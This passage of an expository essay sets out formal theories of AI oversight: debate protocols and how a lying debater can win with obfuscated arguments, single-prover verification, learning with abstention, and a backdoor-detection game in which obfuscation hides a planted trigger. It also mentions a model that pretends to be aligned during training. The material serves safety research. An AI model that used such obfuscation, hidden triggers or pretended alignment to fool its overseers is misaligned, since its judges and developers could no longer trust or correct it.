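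But Shamir's theorem covers only problems with an exact mathematical definition. His verifier needs the program for the computation she is checking, and nobody has a program for a lawyer's opinion of whether a clause is fair. Researchers therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a subroutine that nobody can look inside. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an oracle. Most work on AI oversight avoids this problem by adding a second prover.

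### Debate between two AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every consideration about every destination. If both debaters pick their best moves, the side that wins that line has the better case overall.

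"AI Safety via Debate" models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm to find out which problems she could decide. On its own, the algorithm can solve the problems in P. If one debater, Alice, can propose a solution for it to check, it can decide the problems in NP. If her opponent, Bob, can then object, it can decide a class that is probably larger, and each extra round adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

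Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation that takes 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point and at the end. If her final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which half to examine. Alice then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after twenty rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

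Irving and his co-authors apply the same method to counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12 and 13, and 1 in 14 and 15 | 14 and 15 |
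| 14 and 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. A debate about the numbers below 2²⁰⁰ would take 200 rounds. The judge's work would still be easy, but Bob would have to know which of Alice's counts were wrong, and nobody could count that many primes.

The judge can decide a debate after reading only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes out the value at every gate of a circuit, and her opponent, Bob, names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads the 20 bits of Bob's choice plus that gate's two inputs and output, or 23 bits in all. The paper proves that debate can settle a problem of input length n with a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the problem is in PSPACE (in a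 version that allows a different program for each input length). It would be hard to prove that any problem in NP needs even slightly more than the minimum, such as log₂ n + 6 bits, because that would show that the problem requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n.

Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only". They expected debate to work with real systems only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that this was a question for experiments. In their own experiment, a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4 percent of the time, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debating programs chose the pixels. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human and AI judges in later experiments did better with two debaters than with a single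 adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a liar to win a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal a factor. He and Alice therefore both know that at least one of her claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to know which range contains a factor. If x has 2,048 bits and Bob chooses half of the remaining numbers at random in each round, he ends on a factor with probability about 2⁻²⁰⁴⁷.

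The liar goes uncaught here because factoring is hard, and RSA relies on the same difficulty. The judge could run the Miller-Rabin test herself in this example, but many real questions have no such test. The 2018 theorem still holds because a Bob who plays perfectly can factor. Barnes had also seen obfuscated arguments arise in experiments without anyone designing them.

The 2023 paper changed the definition of debate to deal with this. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater runs in polynomial time and must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, honest debaters need about T log T steps, and the number of questions put to a human does not grow with T. The method requires Alice to write out her whole argument. If she drafts a contract, for example, she must justify every passage, and Bob points to one justification for a person to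 judge. This prevents her from hiding a flaw in steps she never wrote down, but it also restricts the method to arguments that a person could in principle check from beginning to end.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the theorem to an oracle that answers at random. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might say that three-quarters of readers would find a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of readers. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem assumes that they grow by at most a factor K. If each answer's probability changes by at most 0.001, the probability of the final result changes by less than 0.001K. The honest debater then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and a majority vote over 101 independent debates is right about 98 percent of the time.

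The number of human judgements is constant but large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million judgements on a single question, even when K is 1. A version checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, uses different constants. As with encryption, we cannot tell from an asymptotic theorem whether a particular debate would be practical.

### Prover-estimator debate

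The 2025 protocol lets Alice go back to breaking a claim into subclaims without writing everything out. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and Alice earns a reward only if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she said.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she cannot show that his estimate is far off, so she gains very little from the obfuscated argument. Bob's estimates do not have to be correct, as long as Alice cannot distinguish them from the true answers. The protocol uses the idea of computational indistinguishability from cryptography.

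Honest arguments can have this problem too. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. If Bob says that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the one, he is off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim but certain that the conclusion is false. To exclude such arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is changed with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In this example, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of nine drug trials show a benefit, and six of them do. At least two of those six results would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Choosing the two at random changes each of the six with probability one-third, so ρ is 3. An honest Alice may lose if her argument is unstable, but instability does not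 help a dishonest Alice.

The original paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as co-authors. As with the definitions of secure encryption in the 1980s, the definition was precise enough for others to show that it was wrong.

The corrected theorem describes what happens at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob chooses the best reply, and Alice could not have done better by committing to another. At every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, or more than 95 percent when ε = 0.01. But with that ε, ten levels of subclaims and ρ = 3, the theorem assumes that a system of Alice's kind could answer all the subclaims, and that its arguments would be stable, on all but about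 one question in 18 million. Training must also bring the debaters very close to equilibrium. The theorem is therefore about honesty more than ability, because it shows that the rewards lead a system that could be right almost every time to give the right answer at least 95 percent of the time.

To show that a good Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one in stages:

1. Give every combination of answers the same probability.
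2. Look for any test that Alice could use to tell these probabilities from the true answers.
3. If there is one, adjust the probabilities in the direction that weakens the test, and repeat.

This stops after a limited number of adjustments, so the finished Bob is a circuit not much larger than Alice. But step 2 requires the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, and they write that the algorithm "cannot be run". Cryptographers can ignore an attacker that nobody can build, such as one with Bernstein and Lange's lookup table for P-256. A debate, however, relies on Bob to catch the lies, and since nobody knows how to build this program, developers have to hope that training will find it. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion when q is 10.

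### Replacing the estimates with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a successor. In its protocol, Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, Bob says so and Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more for the conclusion, and the debate continues there. After the last level, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

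In the example of the nine trials, if Alice is wrong that most of them show a benefit, at least two of the six statements she relies on must be false. Bob therefore has at least a one in three chance of picking a false one. With ten levels like this, the person judges a false statement with probability at least 1/3¹⁰, or one in 59,049. Repeating the debate a few hundred thousand times makes it almost certain that Alice will be caught, whereas checking every statement at the bottom of the tree would mean judging about 3.5 billion.

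This guarantee is closer to a cryptographic one because it holds for each question separately and against every strategy Alice might use, so it doesn't depend on training reaching an equilibrium. Bob solves an optimisation problem about the structure of the argument and then makes a random choice, without needing to know which subclaims are false. An ordinary program could do this in place of a second AI system.

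Li and Xun's group also proved that no method can do much better while treating human judgement as an oracle. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, and the statements at the bottom are all different, any method needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. In the dispute over 2²⁰ steps, a chain of steps is correct only if both halves are correct, so ρ is 2 and twenty levels give a bound of about 2²⁰ judgements. Debate therefore saves no human judgements over checking all million steps if each step needs one and Bob doesn't know where the error is. The savings come from arguments whose pieces of evidence overlap. Mathematical proofs lack this overlap, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and keep debate for the rest.

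### Oversight with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, at least one of which is truthful, and they use a single prover instead. Others had already shown that a single prover cannot work for every computation with an oracle, because the result might depend on every answer the oracle gives. They therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. If that fraction is 1 percent, a prover can change the result only by falsifying more than 1 percent of the answers, and 500 random checks would miss this less than 1 percent of the time. The prover might also lie about which questions the computation asked, and most of their protocol is there to prevent this.

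Some of these protocols work against provers with unlimited computing power. Others have only computational soundness, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) defines as soundness against provers limited to polynomial time. These use hash functions to hold the prover to its earlier answers, so it could change one only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The supervisor benefits from this hardness, as the honest users of a cipher do.

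*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a small experiment with a single prover. At the largest sizes, the verifier did less work than evaluating the computation directly would take, but the prover did about 60 times more. The computation was a majority vote over many partial views of an image, which the verifier could have estimated without a prover by sampling views.

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train models to prove their own answers. A model that says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6 could add that 6 = 3 × 18 − 48. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must then divide 6, and since 6 divides both, it is the greatest. The verifier needs only a little arithmetic, and a wrong answer fails the check no matter how the model came up with it. According to Chen and colleagues, the soundness requirement for these self-proving models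 is the usual one, but the model only has to prove its correct answers for typical questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that people must design the verifier by hand. The method therefore applies only to problems that already have an interactive proof, which excludes summarizing a contract.

### Agreeing on many objectives

These protocols settle one question at a time, but people want many things from an AI system. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as agreement. Several agents, such as a person and an AI system, exchange messages until their estimates for every objective are close with high probability. Nayebi proved that they can always reach agreement, but the amount of communication can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If the number of objectives also grows exponentially, no method of communicating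 can avoid this. For example, if people wanted something different for each combination of 40 yes-or-no circumstances, there would be about a trillion objectives.

A lower bound like this describes the hardest cases. People's wishes in similar circumstances are usually related, so a system could use what it learned about one wish to predict another. Still, the theorem suggests that a definition of alignment should not require agreement on everything.

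### Comparison with cryptographic guarantees

| Guarantee | Whose behaviour it covers | How often it can fail | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic security | Every polynomial-time adversary | Negligibly often | A hard problem |
| Interactive proof | Every prover | Negligibly often | An exact definition of the statement |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every opponent of an honest debater | 40 percent of debates, reducible by repetition | Correct human judgement, a complete written argument |
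| Prover-estimator debate | Debaters at equilibrium | A fraction 5ε of questions | Correct human judgement, stable arguments, successful training |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Every strategy of Alice's | As rarely as desired, with enough repetition | Correct human judgement, stable arguments |

Cryptographic assumptions can also work against oversight. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) show that these assumptions rule out some safety checks, such as reliable filters much weaker than the model they guard.

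Repeating a debate reduces errors due to chance but not errors that people make consistently. All the debate theorems define the correct answer as whatever the human oracle would say. If most readers overlook a certain flaw in drug trials, a trial with that flaw counts as sound, and Alice should win if she argues that it is. Such errors may matter more in debate than in ordinary supervision because Alice chooses the subclaims, and training rewards her for choosing ones that people wrongly accept. The single-prover protocols are less vulnerable because the computation is fixed in advance, and a robust computation tolerates some wrong answers wherever they occur. But nobody has shown that people's mistakes are rare enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

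*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the person the verifier and takes human error into account. Whoever uses the protocol must supply the rate at which a check passes a false claim and the rate at which the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a person makes a mistake in 1 percent of rounds, independently, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 rounds is about 18 percent. For questions like whether a contract is fair, nobody has a way to measure the person's error rate.

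Complexity theory can therefore define checking an AI system's answers against a judge, with exact limits on the judge's effort, but the judge has to supply the missing rule for winning. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also holds only on average, over questions drawn from the training distribution. A system that learned to be honest on those questions might behave differently on others, and the theorem does not limit how differently.

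## Can learning theory supply the missing foundation?

In a debate, a person judges the end of each argument. A trained system has to handle most cases without a judge, using what it learned from examples, and learning theory studies when this works. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming and asked which concepts a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps. Like Goldwasser and Micali in their work on encryption, he took polynomial time from complexity theory and had to work out the rest of the definition himself.

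### Probably approximately correct

Researchers call Valiant's model probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose a program has to learn to recognise spam. The correct rule f is unknown but belongs to a known class of rules, and emails arrive at random from an unknown distribution D. The program receives some of these emails with their correct labels and outputs its own rule, h. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with f on a new email from D.

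The class is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm works for every f in the class, every D, and every choice of two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule with error at most ε. Its running time must be polynomial in the length of an email, 1/ε and 1/δ.

We can work out how many examples are enough when the class H is finite and the learner outputs any rule that fits them all. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

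m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If each rule takes 100 bits to write down, there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the learner needs only about 8,300 examples. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to 10⁻¹² adds only about 1,400 more. But lowering ε to 2⁻⁴⁰ instead raises the total to about 9 × 10¹³ examples.

The chance of a failed training run can be negligible in the cryptographic sense, but the error rate of the trained rule cannot, because halving the error bound takes twice as many examples. Testing likewise cannot show that a failure rate is negligible.

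The guarantee also assumes that new emails come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that someone labelled those examples correctly. If f is "this is what the user intended", the labels have to come from a person who can tell whether it is. PAC learning shows how far that person's judgments extend to similar cases, but it does not supply the rule for winning that alignment lacks.

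### Why cryptography makes some rules unlearnable

The formula covers the number of examples but not the work of finding a rule that fits them. Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that cryptographic hardness can make this work infeasible. One version of the argument uses cube roots modulo N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 55, the cube of 7 is 343, which leaves remainder 13, so 7 is the cube root of 13 modulo 55. Anyone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can work out that raising a number to the 27th power modulo 55 gives its cube root. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody has published an efficient way to find cube roots without the factors.

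A rule that takes a number and outputs one bit of its cube root has a small circuit, which contains the secret exponent. An attacker who doesn't know the exponent can still make as many labelled examples as she likes by picking a number such as 7, cubing it, and recording 7 as the cube root of 13. If an efficient algorithm could learn such rules from examples, she could train it on her own data, one bit at a time, and then use it to take cube roots. So if cube roots are hard to compute, the class of these rules isn't efficiently learnable, whatever form the learner's output takes. Kearns and Valiant's result covers even circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

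Vanessa Kosoy told the interviewer Petillo that neural networks provably cannot learn certain other networks, yet often succeed on real problems. She infers that the real world has some structure that makes it learnable, but nobody has described that structure mathematically.

### Learning when to abstain

PAC learning guarantees nothing once the data stops coming from the training distribution. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Spammers change the data on purpose, distorting explicit images until detectors accept them. An attacker who finds one mistake can also repeat it, so a rule with a tiny error rate in training is wrong on every input she sends. A learner that must answer every time cannot avoid these errors, so *Beyond Perturbations*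 allows it to abstain.

In their definition, called PQ learning, training examples come from a distribution P and test inputs from any other distribution Q. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold:

Pr[x ∉ S, for x from P] + Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x), for x from Q] ≤ ε.

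The second term is the rate of wrong answers on the test inputs. The first term counts abstentions on P, which stops the learner from succeeding by always abstaining. Villa and colleagues faced this problem when their predicate φ accepted "I don't know". The first term uses P rather than Q because Q might be entirely unfamiliar, and the learner should then abstain almost every time. If Q is close to P, the learner will seldom abstain on Q either.

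Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h as usual. It then searches the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats until it finds no such rule. The true rule f agrees with h on every training example, so if h were still wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, f would be such a rule and the search would have continued. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on other inputs from P.

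Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, restate the guarantee in the terms of interactive proofs. A learner is complete if it rarely abstains on honest inputs, and sound if it answers hostile ones correctly or abstains. They sketch a simpler method, which abstains whenever two rules in the class fit the training data but disagree about the new input. This is sound, but it can abstain far too often. Suppose f marks the numbers in some interval and no training example fell inside it. For any new number, one rule that fits the data marks a tiny interval around it and another marks nothing nearby, so the learner would abstain. Rejectron avoids this by looking at the test inputs together. It can answer "not in the interval" unless suspiciously many of them cluster in a gap between the training examples.

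The guarantee requires seeing a batch of test inputs in advance, so it does not cover a system that must answer immediately. It also needs more data than ordinary PAC learning. The amount depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line this is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. For a class of dimension 10 and a million labelled examples, the theorem limits wrong answers to about 7 percent of test inputs, and abstentions on inputs from P to about 3.5 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that error plus abstention cannot in general fall faster than the square root of the dimension divided by the number of examples. Making this sum ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times more data, whereas making the error ten times smaller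 in ordinary PAC learning takes about ten times more.

The guarantee is stronger than a cryptographic one in one respect, because a version of it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows h and picks test inputs accordingly. But it assumes that f belongs to the class and does not change. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and abstentions below about √η. For example, if that rule is wrong on one input in 10,000, the lowest rate any method can guarantee is roughly one in 100.

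### Which functions can a defender protect?

A model can also behave well on every input except a rare one that sets off bad behaviour. If someone planted that behaviour, it is called a backdoor, and the input is its trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to define when a defender can detect the trigger as it arrives. The game concerns a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

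1. The attacker picks a distribution D and a function f from the class.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The challenger flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function and draw more inputs, and has to say which case it is.

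The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The order of the steps matters because an attacker who could pick both functions after seeing the trigger could start with a function that behaves unusually on it and remove that behavior, instead of adding unusual behavior to a normal function. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

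This game needs no rule for good behaviour, because the original function is the reference. That makes it a rare case in which researchers have stated a safety property of an AI system as exactly as a cryptographic one. But it assumes that a clean version exists, and if a model learned the wrong goal from the start, there is no clean f to compare it with.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability 1 minus about ε times the VC dimension by relearning the function. Suppose ε is one in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs using the function it was given. The chance that f and f* differ on at least one of them is at most about one in five, so the labels usually all match f. The defender learns a new function from this sample and checks whether it agrees with the given one on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority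 vote.

If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, a polynomial-time defender can do the same. The converse is false, at least when every program can consult a random oracle, since Christiano and colleagues constructed a class there that is defendable but not learnable. Decision trees are a more natural class for which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches an end point, which gives the answer. Suppose f and f* are trees with 1,000 end points, inputs are uniformly random, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If f answers x* after a questions and f* after b, the trees also differ on every input with the same answers to those questions, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60. But a random input reaches an end point 30 or more questions deep in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one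 in a million. The trigger therefore almost always reaches an end point more than 30 questions deep in f*, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions.

No efficient defender exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it started from. The attacker takes an obfuscated pseudorandom function as f, then makes f* by changing the function's value at the trigger and obfuscating the result. A defender who could find the change could tell a pseudorandom bit from a random one, so the cryptographic hardness protects the attacker. Christiano and colleagues left open whether the logarithmic-depth circuits in Kearns and Valiant's theorem, which are hard to learn, are also hard to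 defend.

### Alignment as a regret bound

The definitions so far concern programs that answer questions. An agent also takes actions that affect what happens next. Learning theorists judge agents by their regret, the reward they miss while learning. Suppose a gambler can play either of two slot machines, and the better one pays a dollar 60 percent of the time. Over 10,000 rounds the better machine would pay about $6,000, so a gambler who doesn't know which machine is better and earns $5,900 has a regret of $100. If regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches $1,000 after a million rounds, and the average loss per round falls from one cent to a tenth of a cent.

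Kosoy's programme aims to state alignment as a bound of this kind. The reward would be whatever the system's users value, which the system also has to learn. Over time, an aligned system would do almost as well as one that had known the users' values and how the world works from the start. The bound would hold for every world in some class, much as a security definition covers every adversary. Any such proof has to deal with irreversible mistakes and with worlds outside the class.

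Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and only once. In one world, button A earns a point every round forever and button B loses a point every round forever. In another world, the buttons are swapped. If the agent flips a coin, its expected regret after T rounds is T in both worlds, and no strategy can guarantee less. So no learner can have a good regret bound over a class that contains both worlds. Standard theory assumes there are no such traps, but this also rules out the accidents that worry alignment researchers most.

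Even without traps, a world may reward only an agent that enters an n-bit password. Describing that world takes about n bits, but finding the password takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, as with an exhaustive search for a key. A regret bound therefore cannot be polynomial in the length of the world's description. Kosoy suggests a definition that treats the password as a matter of chance, so that the agent isn't penalized for failing to guess it.

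A regret bound is also an average. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems in the institute's research agenda, notes that training a system continually during use gives only this kind of guarantee, so individual errors could still occur. The gambler's regret of $1,000 could come from a million tiny losses or from a thousand rounds in which the gambler lost everything at stake.

### When the true world is not in the class

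An agent can't hold an exact model of a world that contains itself and other agents at least as complex. Bayesian learning, which starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and updates them on evidence, can then become confident of something false. Suppose a learner gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time, and considers no others. The coin is actually fair. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the learner favors the 60 percent hypothesis by odds of about 10²⁹ to one.

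Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which require the learner to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class, whatever the world is like. But these are hard to obtain when the learner also takes actions. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set.

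For example, a hypothesis might state that one slot machine pays at least 40 percent of the time and another pays somewhere between 20 and 90 percent. The best guaranteed rate is 40 percent. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define regret against this guarantee. In each round the learner picks a machine, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is

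R = T·V* − (the learner's expected total reward),

where V* is the best guaranteed reward per round, here 0.4. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. If the second machine happens to pay 90 percent and the learner never finds out, its regret is still zero or less. This is an easier target than agnostic learning, but the true hypothesis only has to be correct as far as it goes. The hypothesis "this machine pays at least 40 percent" can be true of a world far too complicated for the agent to model.

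*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to sequential decisions. In one of its examples, a hypothesis gives a recommended action for each situation and only a lower bound on the average of the reward plus a score for the situation that follows. It makes no prediction about other actions. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction when a hypothesis may allow several answers to the same question.

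These papers showed what an agent could learn with enough data, but not how much computation it would need. Kosoy and Pathak studied that question for a case in which outcomes are points in one ball, choices are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the two. Their learner starts with a narrow set of outcomes that it considers possible, and makes the choice whose worst outcome in that set is best. If the average outcome stays within the set, the learner has earned nearly the guaranteed amount. If not, it enlarges the set to include what it saw. Each enlargement increases the set's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only logarithmically many, and in almost every round the learner earns about as much as it should. Its regret grows roughly like √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, and it runs in polynomial time.

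The definition of efficient learning also requires regret to be at most a polynomial times a power of T below 1, such as T⁰·⁹. If regret only had to grow more slowly than T, a learner that needs exponential time could play badly until enough rounds had passed for its computation to count as polynomial in T. Cryptographers guard against similar loopholes by giving an adversary the string 1ⁿ.

### How far is this from a real system?

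Small changes make Kosoy and Pathak's problem NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape needed to describe which of several distinct outcomes occurred. Another is letting the choices form a general shape with flat sides. In both cases, finding the best choice is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. They also constructed an example where that step is easy but learning is still hard. These are worst-case results, so typical instances might be easier, as they were with knapsacks. The designer of a learning agent would have to find out whether the instances the agent will meet are among the easy ones.

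Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents, but it handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state to track. A world of 100 objects that can each be in ten states has 10¹⁰⁰ states, and standard planning methods take time that grows with the number of states. UK AISI therefore lists as an open problem finding a language for hypotheses that would let an agent plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. It also wants proofs that apply to systems running on real hardware instead of "theoretical proxies".

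Kosoy answers the objection that her agents look nothing like today's models by saying that nobody has a mathematical theory of deep learning, the method that produces those models. If someone finds one, she hopes to add it to her framework. She also told Petillo that the algorithms may change before AI becomes dangerous, and that she wants a theory general enough to cover the humans whose values a system has to learn. This is a reasonable defence of working on the general case, but no proof in her framework currently applies to any deployed language model.

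The other objection is that there may not be enough time to develop a theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which funded Kosoy's early work, had spent years looking for mathematical foundations. By her account, it turned to public outreach and policy because it no longer expected to have time to develop them. Kosoy expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and argued that if regulation did delay it, people would still need a theory to make use of the delay. She has also described a shortage of researchers as the main bottleneck. AI may ease that shortage. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their regret bound from about T^(2/3) to about √T. For a million rounds, ignoring other factors, that reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

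### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts much closer to trained networks. The PAC formula suggests that large networks should generalise badly. A network with a billion adjustable numbers, or weights, of 16 bits each could be any of 2^(16 billion) functions, so the formula requires about a trillion examples to guarantee an error of 1 percent. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) attributes the better performance of real networks to degeneracy, meaning that one can change many of a network's weights in certain directions without affecting what it does.

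The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, λ. The loss measures how badly a network does on its training data. Near a setting of the weights where the loss is lowest, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks like ε raised to the power λ as ε shrinks. If the network has one weight w and the loss is w², these settings have width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. With k weights and no degeneracy, λ would be k/2, but in a real network it can be much smaller.

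A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose region U has a loss of 0.02 and a learning coefficient of 10, and region V has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 100.

| Examples | Free energy of U | Free energy of V | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 1,021 | U |
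| 1,000,000 | 20,138 | 11,382 | V |

The learner starts with the simpler solution and switches to the more accurate one at about 104,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the probability of each region depends exponentially on its free energy. Hoogland compares it to a phase transition, like water freezing.

This result bears on the theory of which programs training tends to produce, for which the comparison with cryptography had no candidate. But it describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. Hoogland acknowledges this difference and proposes deriving predictions from the ideal case and testing them on real networks. UK AISI lists as an open question whether learning coefficients, measured during training, can predict sudden changes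 in a model's abilities or honesty.

If they can, developers would have a useful warning sign, but not a definition of alignment. The learning coefficient measures how tightly the training data constrains the weights, and a simple solution need not be the one people wanted. Hoogland's example of the danger is a model that pretends to be aligned and behaves exactly like an aligned one on the training distribution. If the two have the same loss, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lower coefficient, which could be the model that is pretending.

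## Can decision theory supply the missing foundation?

A model that pretends to be aligned differs from an aligned one in what it is trying to achieve, and learning theory has no term for that. Decision theory does. It studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, should choose when it is unsure what will follow. The agent's utility function gives each possible outcome o a number U(o), which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action a is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

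EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o).

An action with a 30 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 percent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions always chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. One condition, transitivity, requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

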